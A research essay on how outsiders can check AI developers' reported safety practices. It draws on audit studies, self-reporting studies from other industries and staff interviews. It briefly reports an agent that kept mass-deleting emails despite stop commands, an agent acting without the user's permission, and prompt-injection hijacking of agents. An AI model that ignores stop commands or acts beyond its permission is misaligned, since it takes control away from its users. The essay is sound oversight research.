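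The larger problem is that the institute has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The assumption is hard to avoid, but it means a company's incentive to be honest has to come from elsewhere, such as the law, the press or its own staff. The institute also uses news reports and benchmark results, which companies don't control, so a false answer might conflict with other evidence in the same grading sheet.

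The same edition warns that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to their actual safety practices. This doesn't contradict the assumption about official reports, because a company can make a promise sincerely and abandon it a year later. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger points, so an inventory that had recorded those pledges would have been accurate at the time.

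### Would it help not to score firms at all?

The 2024 AI Agent Index published no scorecards, partly to discourage gaming. Without a score, a company has less to gain from a vague sentence or a token policy, but it also has less reason to reply.

In the Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues accept the opposite trade-off. They acknowledge that firms can game transparency scores, and they quote Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They score firms anyway because they want to change how companies behave as well as describe it. The 14 points of new information in 2024 suggest that scoring works, at least for disclosure. An inventory without scores might have recorded behaviour that was more natural, but it might also have recorded much less.

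Leaving out scores also does less than it seems to reduce firms' incentive to look good. Journalists can still rank firms by counting the filled cells in a table. Some developers also told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 index because customers had asked about transparency, so they would have had a reason to look good even without a published ranking.

### Four fields where researchers could check the answers

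Researchers outside AI have compared what organisations report about themselves with evidence from other sources. The closest parallel to an inventory of AI safety practices is a survey by Leapfrog, an American nonprofit that rates hospitals. Hospitals report what they have done to adopt recommended safety practices, and Leapfrog turns the answers into a score.

Kernisan and colleagues (2009), in *Association Between Hospital-Reported Leapfrog Safe Practices Scores and Inpatient Mortality*, tested whether patients were less likely to die in hospitals with higher scores. Of the 1,075 hospitals that completed the 2006 survey, they could match 155 to a national database of patient records, covering about 1.8 million hospital stays. They divided the hospitals into four groups by score and adjusted for how ill the patients were. The death rates from the lowest-scoring group to the highest were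 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%, so patients were not less likely to die in hospitals with higher scores.

The hospitals may have adopted the practices they reported, and those practices may have prevented injuries without affecting deaths. Each death rate also had a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Similarly, an inventory of AI developers' safety practices could be completely accurate and still be a poor guide to which products are safe.

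AI developers have no equivalent of the death rate, but the Safety Index allows a rough comparison. Its safety-frameworks domain depends mostly on what companies have written, while its current-harms domain includes benchmark results and real incidents. If we convert the 2026 letter grades to numbers, the two domains correlate at about 0.7 across the nine firms. Most of this correlation comes from the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do well in both. Among the other six, it is only about 0.1. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and got C− for current harms, while Meta got C− for its framework and D− for current harms. Six firms are far too few to support a strong conclusion, and the current-harms grade also covers matters such as military contracts.

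Nursing homes provide better evidence of actual inflation. The US government gives each home one to five stars. It starts with a rating from an official inspection, then adds or subtracts stars for staffing and quality of care. In the years that Xu Han, Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal studied, homes reported the staffing and quality figures themselves, so a home with three stars from its inspection could reach five by reporting excellent figures.

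In *Winning at All Costs* (2018), Han, Yaraghi and Gopal combined the ratings of 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013 with financial records and complaints made to the state. Homes that gained stars tended to become more profitable too, so they had a financial reason to report good figures. The researchers concluded that some of the improvement came from inflated reports, and they used a statistical model to identify 6% to 8.5% of the homes under suspicion as likely inflators. They didn't audit the homes to confirm these predictions.

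If AI developers inflated their answers at the same rate as nursing homes, there would be a 55% to 68% chance that at least one of the 13 firms in the Transparency Index had done so. The true rate could be quite different. The index's three top-ranked firms may have the incentives most similar to those of nursing homes, because they sell to other businesses, which care about the answers. That is a reason to check their reports carefully, though a company with good practices and demanding customers would also score well. A statistical model like the one for nursing homes would be useless for 13 firms, because it needs data on hundreds of organisations to identify suspicious patterns.

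American industrial plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals each year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, compared these reports with concentrations measured by government air monitors. Plants reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls.

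They also examined the first digits of the reported amounts. In many sets of naturally occurring figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The amounts reported for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants reported them inaccurately. Some of the errors may have been innocent, because the rules let plants estimate their emissions instead of measuring them, and an air monitor also picks up pollution from other sources.

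The plants were legally required to report, while most answers to AI inventories are voluntary, so there is little reason to expect AI developers to be more accurate. The study also gives reason to interpret trends cautiously: if more companies tell the Future of Life Institute each year that they have a whistleblowing policy or an emergency plan, their practices may be improving, or they may be learning which answers earn credit. Digit tests won't help distinguish between these explanations, since most answers in an AI inventory are words.

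In the fourth study, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou measured selective disclosure directly at 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. For each company, they compared the share of environmental impacts it disclosed with the share of its estimated environmental damage that those impacts caused. Suppose a company reports eight of its ten impacts, but the two it leaves out cause 70% of the damage. It has disclosed 80% of its impacts but only 30% of its damage, and the 50-point gap measures its selectivity.

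The study found that more damaging companies disclosed less selectively, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. This complicates the case for leaving out scores. The 2024 Agent Index team cites the study to support its worry about gaming, and the study does show that selective disclosure happens. But it also suggests that companies disclose more honestly under greater scrutiny, and a public ranking is one way to increase scrutiny. The study compared countries' general levels of scrutiny, so it didn't test whether being ranked has this effect.

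Nobody can yet calculate the same measure for AI developers, because there is no accepted estimate of how much harm each undisclosed fact conceals. A developer earns one point on the Transparency Index for publishing terms of use and one for evaluating a model's risks before release, although the public learns far more about safety from the second. If the finding about scrutiny also holds for AI developers, the most selective answers will come from companies that few outsiders investigate, such as makers of workplace agents, rather than from OpenAI or Google.

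## Which safety practices can be tested without the firm's cooperation?

Outsiders can test a safety practice if carrying it out means interacting with customers, websites or the public. The usual method is an audit study, in which researchers send organisations controlled requests and record how they behave, generally without telling them about the study. In the best-known version, researchers send employers near-identical CVs under different names and count the interview invitations.

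Researchers send firms requests that are identical except for one detail, such as the name, and randomly assign which firm gets which version. Each group should then have a similar mix of careful and careless firms, so a large difference between groups probably comes from that detail. The researchers also decide in advance how to classify each kind of response, so they can't pick a convenient definition after seeing the replies.

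In an audit, a firm's failure to respond is a result, whereas in an inventory based on questionnaires it is missing data. When an employer ignores a CV sent as part of an audit, for example, the applicant gets no interview, whatever the employer's reason.

### Shopping for anonymous companies

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. Most are legitimate, but criminals can hide behind one if nobody can trace its owner, so international rules require firms that set up shell companies to identify their customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games* (2012), tested whether these firms follow the rules. Their experiment is the closest model for studying AI developers because many of the firms never replied.

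The team posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a confidential company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. In the baseline email he came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. Other versions changed his background or added a sentence:

- **Corruption:** he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement.
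- **Terrorism:** he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.
- **Penalties:** he mentioned the international rules and the legal penalties for breaking them.
- **Premium:** he offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

After about a week, the team wrote again to firms that hadn't replied. Two people coded each reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The table shows outcomes for the international sample as percentages of all emails sent.

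| Email | No identity documents required | Some documents | Certified documents | Refused service | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9% | 16% | 19% | 11% | 45% |
| Corruption | 9% | 14% | 15% | 8% | 54% |
| Terrorism | 5% | 11% | 15% | 10% | 58% |
| Penalties | 8% | 19% | 16% | 8% | 50% |
| Premium | 6% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 50% |

Overall, 48% of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identification. Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one that required no documents, but only about eight in rich countries. Mentioning penalties made no clear difference internationally, but in a separate American sample, a warning about the US tax authority cut the share of firms offering an anonymous company from 11% to 8%.

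Some of the silent firms may have been obeying the rules by ignoring a customer who looked suspicious. To check, the team sent a harmless message to every firm that had answered none of its emails, asking only whether it was still in business and helping customers. About nine in ten still didn't reply, so most of the silence had little to do with the customer.

Firms did not answer 58% of the terrorism emails, compared with 45% of the baseline emails. Because assignment was random, about 13 of those 58 percentage points were a reaction to the customer. This is compatible with the follow-up result, because the harmless message didn't go to firms that had answered one consultant and ignored another.

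How researchers count firms that don't reply can also change a finding. Findley and colleagues worry that the corruption email reduced the share of firms demanding certified documents from 19% to 15%. But among firms that replied, the share hardly changed (34% for the baseline email and 33% for the corruption email). Nearly all of the drop came from fewer firms replying, so the drop isn't good evidence that firms checked corrupt-looking customers less carefully.

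*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed part of the same project, comparing firms' behaviour with official assessments of their countries' laws. Even the most relevant assessment explained less than 4% of the variation in whether firms complied. Inventories based on documents could have the same weakness, since a developer's written safety policy may not reliably predict how it treats people who contact it.

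### Asking app developers for personal data

Researchers can learn more from a firm's reply if they already know the right answer. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (Samarin, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) used a California law that lets residents ask a company what personal data it holds about them. The team chose 109 popular Android apps whose privacy policies mentioned the law. A tester used each app for 15 to 20 minutes, entering invented personal details on a phone that recorded everything the app sent. The team then asked each developer for the personal data it held.

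Eighty developers responded, 69 of them with substantive answers, and all but one of the 69 supplied actual data. However, the phone recordings showed that 55 of the 69 had left out identifiers that their apps had collected, and 21 had left out location data, so compliance was worse than a count of replies would have suggested.

The team also needed less deception than Findley and colleagues did. The testers really were California residents, the law allows requests under a pseudonym, and the developers had said publicly that they would answer.

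### What outsiders can observe about an AI agent

Several fields in the 2025 Agent Index describe behaviour that Staufer and colleagues could have tested, though they ran no experiments. The table lists a possible test for each field, next to what the researchers found in public documents.

| Practice | Possible test | What the documents show for the 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stop controls | Start a long task in a dummy account, press stop and count the actions that follow | 20 have a documented way to pause or stop |
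| Approval prompts | Ask the agent to buy something from the researchers' own test shop and see whether it checks first | Three command-line agents and four browser agents ask before certain risky steps |
| Disclosure of AI identity | Have the agent write to a researcher and see whether the message mentions AI | 21 have no documented default |
| Identification to websites | Send the agent to the researchers' own website and read the server's log | Seven publish stable identifiers, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser |
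| Handling of vulnerability reports | Ask how to report a flaw and time the answer | 18 have a bug bounty or a disclosure programme |

Documented safety features such as stop controls need testing because they can fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that began mass-deleting emails from a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated stop commands. An annotator who saw only that an agent accepted stop commands would have had no reason to doubt that they worked.

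*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined approval prompts in five commercial agents in May and June 2026. By default, Claude and Codex frequently asked for the user's permission, while ChatGPT freely took actions, such as accessing Gmail, that would have needed permission on the user's own computer. According to the study, products can also appear to give users control while reducing their actual control. A tester should therefore record both whether a prompt appears and what the agent does after it.

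Researchers have also built tools for recognising agents from the website's side, including the test website in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and the fingerprinting approach in *FP-Agent* (2026). ChatGPT Agent is the easiest of the 30 to check because it signs its web requests cryptographically, and any website can verify the signature. Other developers prefer their agents to blend in with other visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The agent's developer had chosen not to announce it to websites.

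There is more evidence about what firms promise to do with vulnerability reports than about what they actually do. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on matters such as response times, compared with 31% of those that didn't mention AI. They read the policies but sent no reports, so their study doesn't show how many vendors keep these promises. Responses seem to vary. After the security firm Zenity Labs reported ways to hijack several companies' agents, some vendors issued patches and others called the behaviour intended, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*.

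A test of software has one great advantage over an email, because researchers can repeat it without taking up anyone's time at the company. If an agent stops correctly in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a safeguard works in all 20 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 14%. With 100 successful trials, the limit falls to 3%. These figures apply only to the version and settings tested. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, asks for approval by default, but a customer can set it to run in the background without asking. Many enterprise agents also require a paid subscription, which makes them harder to test than chatbots.

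A few dozen firms can be enough for a useful study of this kind. Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University sent 40 retailers' websites an automatic signal asking them not to use visitors' data for targeted advertising. They then browsed other sites to see which adverts appeared, and 12 of the 40 retailers still seemed to be targeting them with adverts.

Outsiders can only partly test guardrails and sandboxing. They can show that defences are flawed, as security researchers did in 2025 by finding several prompt-injection vulnerabilities in Perplexity's Comet. But a failed attack is only weak evidence that defences work, because a better attacker might succeed.

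Customers cannot observe some safety practices by using a product. For example, using Agentforce does not reveal which evaluations Salesforce ran before release, how many people work on safety or who had the authority to delay the launch. An agent may behave well because the company was careful or because it was lucky. To learn about these practices, researchers still depend on documents, staff or a legal duty to report.

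### An example study: where do I report a flaw?

Suppose researchers want to know whether the companies in the Agent Index answer a simple question about security, and whether they treat academics better than ordinary users. The study's subjects are the 22 developers rather than their individual agents, because separate emails about each of OpenAI's products would probably reach the same team.

Two members of the research team open an account with each product so that they can truthfully call themselves users. Each then writes: "I use your agent. If I found a security problem in it, where should I report it, and how soon would someone normally reply?" They send the message to the developer's published security address or, if there isn't one, to customer support. They ask about a security problem rather than a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safety rules) because Piao and colleagues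 found that only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

Two researchers write to every developer, six weeks apart. One uses a university address and signs as a security researcher, while the other uses a personal address and gives no affiliation. The team randomises which message comes first and which researcher plays which role, so a friendlier writing style can't favour one type of sender. It randomises separately within large and small companies, much as Allred and colleagues did with types of country and firm.

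The team waits 30 days for a reply after each message and sends one reminder on day 10. It avoids the Christmas holidays. If an email bounces, the team tries the developer's next published address.

**The coding.** The team registers the following categories in advance:

| Code | What the developer does within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Full answer | Names a place to report the flaw and says how soon someone will reply |
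| Partial answer | Names a place but gives no time |
| Redirect | Points only to a general help page or form |
| Refusal | Declines to answer, or says that it takes no reports |
| Silence | Sends nothing, or only an automatic receipt |

The main outcome is whether a developer gives a full or partial answer. The researchers follow one redirect before coding the outcome, since 16 of the developers that Samarin and colleagues contacted told them to use a different channel. Two people code each reply without knowing which sender received it. They judge only what the reply says, not whether a person wrote it, because many of these companies sell software that answers customers' emails and the coders would have no reliable way to tell.

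The study compares how often each type of sender gets an answer. It could also help explain why some developers did not reply to the Agent Index, whose team knows which ones ignored its email. If those developers also ignore a two-sentence security question, they may just handle email badly. If they answer it promptly, they are more likely to have decided not to help the Index, though the Index's request may have gone to a different department.

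### How much could 22 developers show?

The study could detect only a very large difference between the two types of sender. Suppose developers answer 80% of university enquiries and 50% of private ones. If each developer received only one message, with 11 developers in each group, a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would detect this gap about 17% of the time. Even if the true rates were 90% and 30%, it would miss the difference about a quarter of the time.

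Sending both messages to every developer makes favouritism easier to detect, because the study then compares each company with itself. Only developers that answer one sender and ignore the other provide evidence about favouritism. If six answer only the university and none answers only the private user, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. If only five answer the university alone, the probability is about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

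Suppose 35% of developers answer only the university sender and 5% answer only the private one. The gap in response rates is 30 points, and the study has about a 52% chance of detecting it. If 45% answer only the university sender, the gap is 40 points and the chance is about 75%, below the 80% that researchers normally aim for. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be very weak evidence that developers treat everyone alike.

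The study is more useful as a description of the 22 developers, since it covers all of them and has no sampling error. Luck still affects individual results, because a developer that answers half of such emails at random has a 25% chance of ignoring both, and would then look like one that never answers.

### Deception and staff time

Audit studies take up people's time without their consent, and researchers often deceive them. Findley and colleagues argue that deception is acceptable only if the burden is small, nobody suffers, the benefits are significant and no honest method would work. They estimated that each reply took three to five minutes, and they destroyed all information that could identify the firms. A university ethics board approved their study.

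An ethics board's decision doesn't guarantee that a study is harmless. In 2021, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar emailed websites, sometimes posing as real users, to ask how they handled requests under privacy law. Princeton's board had decided that this wasn't research on human subjects, because the questions were about companies' policies. But the researchers asked for an answer within 45 days, and their wording made some recipients fear a lawsuit or a regulator, as MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) objected that small sites would have to pay outside lawyers to draft a reply. Mayer apologised, stopped the study and deleted all the responses.

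Samarin and colleagues spent more than a year working out how to do their study ethically, even though their review board also decided that it wasn't human-subjects research. They wrote only to companies that had promised to answer, and avoided legal questions and anything that sounded like a threat. These precautions matter more than the board's ruling, which was the same in both cases.

The example study follows them. Its senders are real people with real accounts, and its question implies no legal threat. The senders conceal that they are doing research, so the team should tell every developer afterwards and let it object. At ten minutes per reply, answering the 44 messages would take the whole industry about seven hours, much less than a single company might spend on a 100-indicator transparency report.

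Naming the firms is harder to justify. Findley and colleagues could protect their subjects by publishing only totals, but readers of an inventory want to know which developer ignored the email. The example study should still publish only totals, because two messages are too few to support a public accusation and the blame could fall on one identifiable employee. Researchers can fairly name the company when they repeatedly test an agent's stop button, since those tests measure a product and expose no individual.

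### Legal risk to the researchers

Sending an ordinary question to a published address is unlikely to break any law or contract. Findley and colleagues kept their riskier study legal by stopping before they bought anything, because signing legal documents under a false name would have been a crime. Tests of the agents themselves are riskier, because the product's terms of service may forbid them. Piao and colleagues quote one policy that strictly prohibits any action that could harm the company's language-model systems, and a cautious lawyer might apply that rule even to gentle tests.

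Researchers can reduce the risk by using their own accounts, websites and inboxes, and by never accessing other customers' data. They can also look for a safe-harbour clause, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the vulnerability policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Such clauses may not cover a study of approval prompts or AI disclosure, because that kind of study looks for poor conduct rather than security flaws.

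Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They want developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for doing safety research in the public interest. The promise about accounts matters because a company can end a study by closing the researcher's account. But developers would have to agree to both promises, and one that ignores inventories has little reason to make outside testing easier.

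### Can one enquiry stand for a general practice?

A company that recognises a test may behave unusually well. Findley and colleagues' project used 33 different email texts, in case firms compared the messages they received. The risk is greater with only 22 developers, many of which know one another. Someone could also look up the private sender's name and find a university web page. Sending the two messages six weeks apart and wording them differently would make detection less likely, but researchers couldn't rule it out.

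Even when a company doesn't know it is being tested, a single enquiry shows only how it treated one person at one time. In *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann report that the share of data requests that vendors fulfilled ranged from 15% to 53% over a study lasting several years. A single round could have made the same industry look either fairly compliant or largely non-compliant, so researchers should repeat the enquiry before treating the result as evidence of a company's usual practice.

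First replies are sometimes a better guide than this suggests. Before Global Shell Games, Sharman followed 45 providers of shell companies through to the final step of a purchase, and none changed its requirements. AI developers might be less consistent, since telling someone where to report a flaw is much easier than fixing it. The example study measures only whether a developer answers the question. To find out whether the developer fixes flaws, researchers would have to report a real one and wait.

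## What can interviews with staff and executives add?

Interviews can reveal what outsiders can't test and documents don't record. A policy may require a safety review before every release, but only the people involved can say whether anyone reviewed the latest release. They may also know who could have stopped that release, and what happened to a questionnaire that the company never answered.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the company's executives. It also advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Documents can show that such a power exists, but an interviewer could ask whether anyone has used it.

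Interviews could also explain some of the missing responses. A short interview with whoever received the spring 2025 safety survey at Google DeepMind might show whether the survey got stuck between teams.

Researchers call interviews with staff and executives "elite interviews" because they choose interviewees for their position or inside knowledge. The best-informed person may be fairly junior, such as the engineer who set up accounts for outside testers.

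### Choosing the people and the questions

Researchers need to interview the people who took part in a decision to reconstruct it, and a random sample of staff could miss them all. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, therefore argues for choosing interviewees by their role and by asking participants who else was involved. For a pre-release safety test, the obvious choices are the head of evaluations, the product manager and the engineer who worked with the testers. Interviewing all three at each of the 22 developers in the AI Agent Index would take 66 interviews.

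Interviewees tend to recommend colleagues who agree with them, so researchers should start with at least two people who don't know each other well. Solarino and Aguinis (2021), in *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, advise starting outside the researcher's network, with whoever is most likely to challenge their assumptions. For academics who study AI safety, this probably means interviewing product managers and lawyers before the safety researchers they meet at conferences.

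Getting the interviews is hard. Kenneth Goldstein's *Getting in the Door* (2002), a standard guide for political scientists, recommends persistence and flexibility, partly because the people who are easiest to reach may differ from the rest. Solarino and Aguinis asked 62 researchers who had published interviews with business leaders what their main difficulties were, and 37 gave usable replies. Of these, 78% mentioned access and 30% getting honest answers. One researcher in their review needed nearly two years of calls and meetings to interview two executives at a manufacturer.

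Jeffrey Berry warns in *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) that interviewees have no duty to be objective and often exaggerate their own part in events. He recommends using several sources and asking people to criticise their own case. Asking about events instead of opinions also helps. People can easily answer "Does your company take safety seriously?" with a slogan, whereas an answer to "When did a test result last delay a release?" can include a date, a product and the names of other people to ask. If the interviewee can't think of a delay, there may never have been one, or they may be too new to the company to know of it.

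Chief executives are often the wrong people to interview because they may give the company's official position. One researcher told Solarino and Aguinis that this is less of a problem with managers just below the top and with executives who have retired or left. A head of evaluations is also more likely than a chief executive to remember which version of a model the testers received.

Researchers should also report who refused. In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel examined 145 articles based on elite interviews, published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023. About 71% did not discuss how the researchers had recruited people, and 26% did not give the number of interviews. Readers of such an article can't tell how many people refused. For an inventory, researchers could list how many people they approached in each role at each company, how many refused and how many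 never replied, so that readers would know if every safety engineer at one company refused and nobody at another did.

### Four ways interviews can mislead

**Companies choose their spokespeople.** Researchers who ask a press office for an interview will probably meet someone the company trusts to represent it well. Three such people may give the same account because they attended the same briefing. Researchers can reduce this bias by contacting people directly and recording who arranged each interview. If the press office arranged every interview, researchers should treat the interviewees' agreement as one statement by the company.

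**Agreements stop some staff from speaking freely.** In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. A company with stricter agreements could look safer because fewer of its former employees are free to talk. Researchers should record how many people declined an interview because of an agreement and treat their accounts as missing data. They should not press anyone to break an agreement, since whistleblower laws may not protect someone who talks to an academic.

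**People who leave may be unusually critical.** Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety staff think its testing is poor. If 30% of those 20 leave, but only 5% of the other 80 do, six critics and four others will leave. A researcher who interviewed all ten would find 60% critical, three times the share among the original staff. Interviewing the 90 who stayed would give 16%, much closer to the original 20%, provided they felt free to speak. To correct for this, researchers can look for people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a move to another city, and ask every leaver what the company did well. Leavers' memories of particular events are more useful than their overall verdicts.

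**Researchers may soften their findings** if they need the same company's help next year. One safeguard is to have someone who never deals with the company score the interview transcripts. The team should also agree in writing with the company, before the first interview, that it may correct facts but can't approve conclusions.

### How economists score companies by interview

The World Management Survey is the best model for scoring companies' practices by interview. Its first large wave, reported in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007), covered 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Bloom and Van Reenen scored each firm from 1 to 5 on each of 18 practices, including how it tracked performance and decided promotions.

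Interviewers phoned plant managers, who were senior enough to know the whole plant but still close to its daily work. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring them. The interviewers asked open questions, such as "can you tell me how you promote your employees?", and kept asking for examples until they could choose a score. A yes-or-no question about promoting the longest-serving staff might have hinted at the right answer.

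The interviewers didn't know how well the firms were performing either. They received only names and contact details, and few of them would have heard of the median firm, which had 675 employees. This kept them from giving a firm high scores just because it was profitable. The concealment from managers was a mild deception. A Stanford ethics committee approved it, and the team sent managers an explanation afterwards.

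The team interviewed managers at 54% of the firms. Interviewers made a median of 6.4 contacts to arrange each interview. They described the study to firms as "a piece of work" because many firms refuse anything that sounds like market research. They asked about factory operations first and about pay and dismissals last. Germany's central bank and the UK Treasury endorsed the project in writing.

Bloom and Van Reenen tested for nonresponse bias by comparing the firms that took part with the full list they had sampled from. The participants were slightly larger but did not differ systematically in financial performance. This makes serious bias less likely, although company accounts can't show whether the firms that didn't take part treated their staff worse.

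They also interviewed a second manager at 64 of the firms, usually at a different plant and with a different interviewer. The two scores had a correlation of 0.734, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Measurement error accounted for about 25% of the variation in firms' average scores and 42% of the variation in scores for individual practices. In an inventory, a single cell about outside testing would probably also be less reliable than a company's total score, because errors partly cancel out in the total.

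Later results were less impressive. *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) reports a response rate of about 40% and a correlation of 0.51 between first and second interviews at 222 firms. The later correlation is probably the safer guide, since it comes from more than three times as many firms. Some of the disagreement between interviews may reflect real differences, because two plants owned by one company can be run differently.

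Several interviews per company give a more reliable score. If ρ is the correlation between two single interviews and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of an average of k interviews is:

R = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

R is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between companies.

| Interviews per company | R if ρ = 0.51 | R if ρ = 0.734 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
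| 2 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The second interview adds more than the third. The formula overstates the benefit of more interviews if a press office briefed all the interviewees, because their errors would then be correlated.

Two interviews can also agree and both be wrong, because the managers may exaggerate in the same way. Bloom and Van Reenen therefore compared the scores with independent financial data, and found that better-scoring firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Bloom and colleagues also describe a related written questionnaire with fixed answers, which produced about the same correlation, 0.5, when two managers at the same plant filled it in. They still expect interviews to be more accurate, because an interviewer can ask for examples and follow up on vague answers.

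### Could the method work for AI developers?

*World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) reports a cost of $300 to $500 per interview, so 66 interviews would cost about $20,000 to $33,000. The real cost would probably be higher, because the survey spreads the cost of training and equipment over many calls, and a head of evaluations at an AI company may be harder to reach than a plant manager.

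Researchers could easily copy the open questions. An interviewer could say, "Take me through the last month before your latest release," instead of asking whether outsiders test a model before release, and then ask who tested the model, which version they had and what happened to their findings. To hide that it does little testing, a company would have to invent a month of events, which is much harder than ticking "yes".

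Blinding either the interviewers or the staff would be much harder at an AI developer. Anyone qualified to interview OpenAI's staff already has an opinion of OpenAI, and its staff know that outsiders grade AI companies on safety. Misleading staff about the purpose of the interview would also be harder to justify if the inventory named their employer. The World Management Survey presents its interviews as confidential and doesn't publish a ranking of named firms, which probably helps its response rate.

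A second person could score the transcripts with company and product names removed. This would work better for makers of workplace agents than for the most famous laboratories, which a scorer can recognise from their methods. In the World Management Survey, a supervisor listens to many of the calls and scores them separately. Doing the same here would be a useful check even if both scorers recognised the company.

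Researchers could easily copy the test for nonresponse because they already know each developer's size, main customers and number of blank safety cells in the AI Agent Index. If the companies that refuse interviews also have the most blanks, the interviews probably give too favourable a picture of the industry.

### What researchers have asked AI companies' staff

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the best-known survey to include staff at leading AI companies, covered what the companies should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) answered. The respondents rated 50 statements about safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

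Almost all respondents (98%) agreed that companies building AGI should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. This agreement makes it harder for a company to dismiss these practices as eccentric. However, the survey doesn't show which companies follow them, because someone who strongly supports outside audits may work for a company that has never had one. Respondents could also decline to say what kind of organisation they worked for, and the survey put OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta in one category.

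For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into the development of AI products. They found that technology companies' policies often had little connection with what the companies did. Product launches took priority, ethical goals were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success, and frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships. This is good evidence that a written policy can fail in practice, but the study does not show which AI developers' safety policies have failed.

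Interviews with staff at named developers would be more useful to an inventory but riskier for the interviewees. If a researcher quoted "a member of the safety staff" at Z.ai, which reported a team of "10+", colleagues might easily guess who it was.

### What one insider can establish

Without systematic interviews, the public mostly hears from people who resign. In May 2024, Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

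Leike ran the team that needed the computing power, so he was in an excellent position to know about it. Other people could also check the claim. The same month, *Fortune* cited several people familiar with the team who said it had never received the computing power OpenAI publicly promised it in 2023. An inventory could reasonably record that a safety team lacked promised resources.

Leike's verdict on OpenAI's priorities is harder to use. He knew the company well, but another senior employee could have seen the same events and thought the balance was right. He also joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks, which is a reason for some caution about his general judgement but hardly matters for a claim that several others confirmed. Altman's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because he conceded that there was more to do but didn't say whether the team had received its computing power.

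Neither man's statement shows whether OpenAI skipped a particular test on a particular model, so a researcher who wanted to know that would have to ask about the test.

### Two informants, one document and one cell

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, releases an AI agent on 6 March. Researchers want to know whether outsiders tested it for safety before release, and they have three sources.

| Source | Account | First-hand knowledge? | Company's choice? |
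|---|---|---|---|
| System card | "External experts tested the agent before launch" | Unclear | Yes |
| Product manager | A security firm tested the release version in February | No, read a summary | Yes |
| Former engineer | The firm tested an older version in February and received the release version on 9 March | Yes, set up the access | No |

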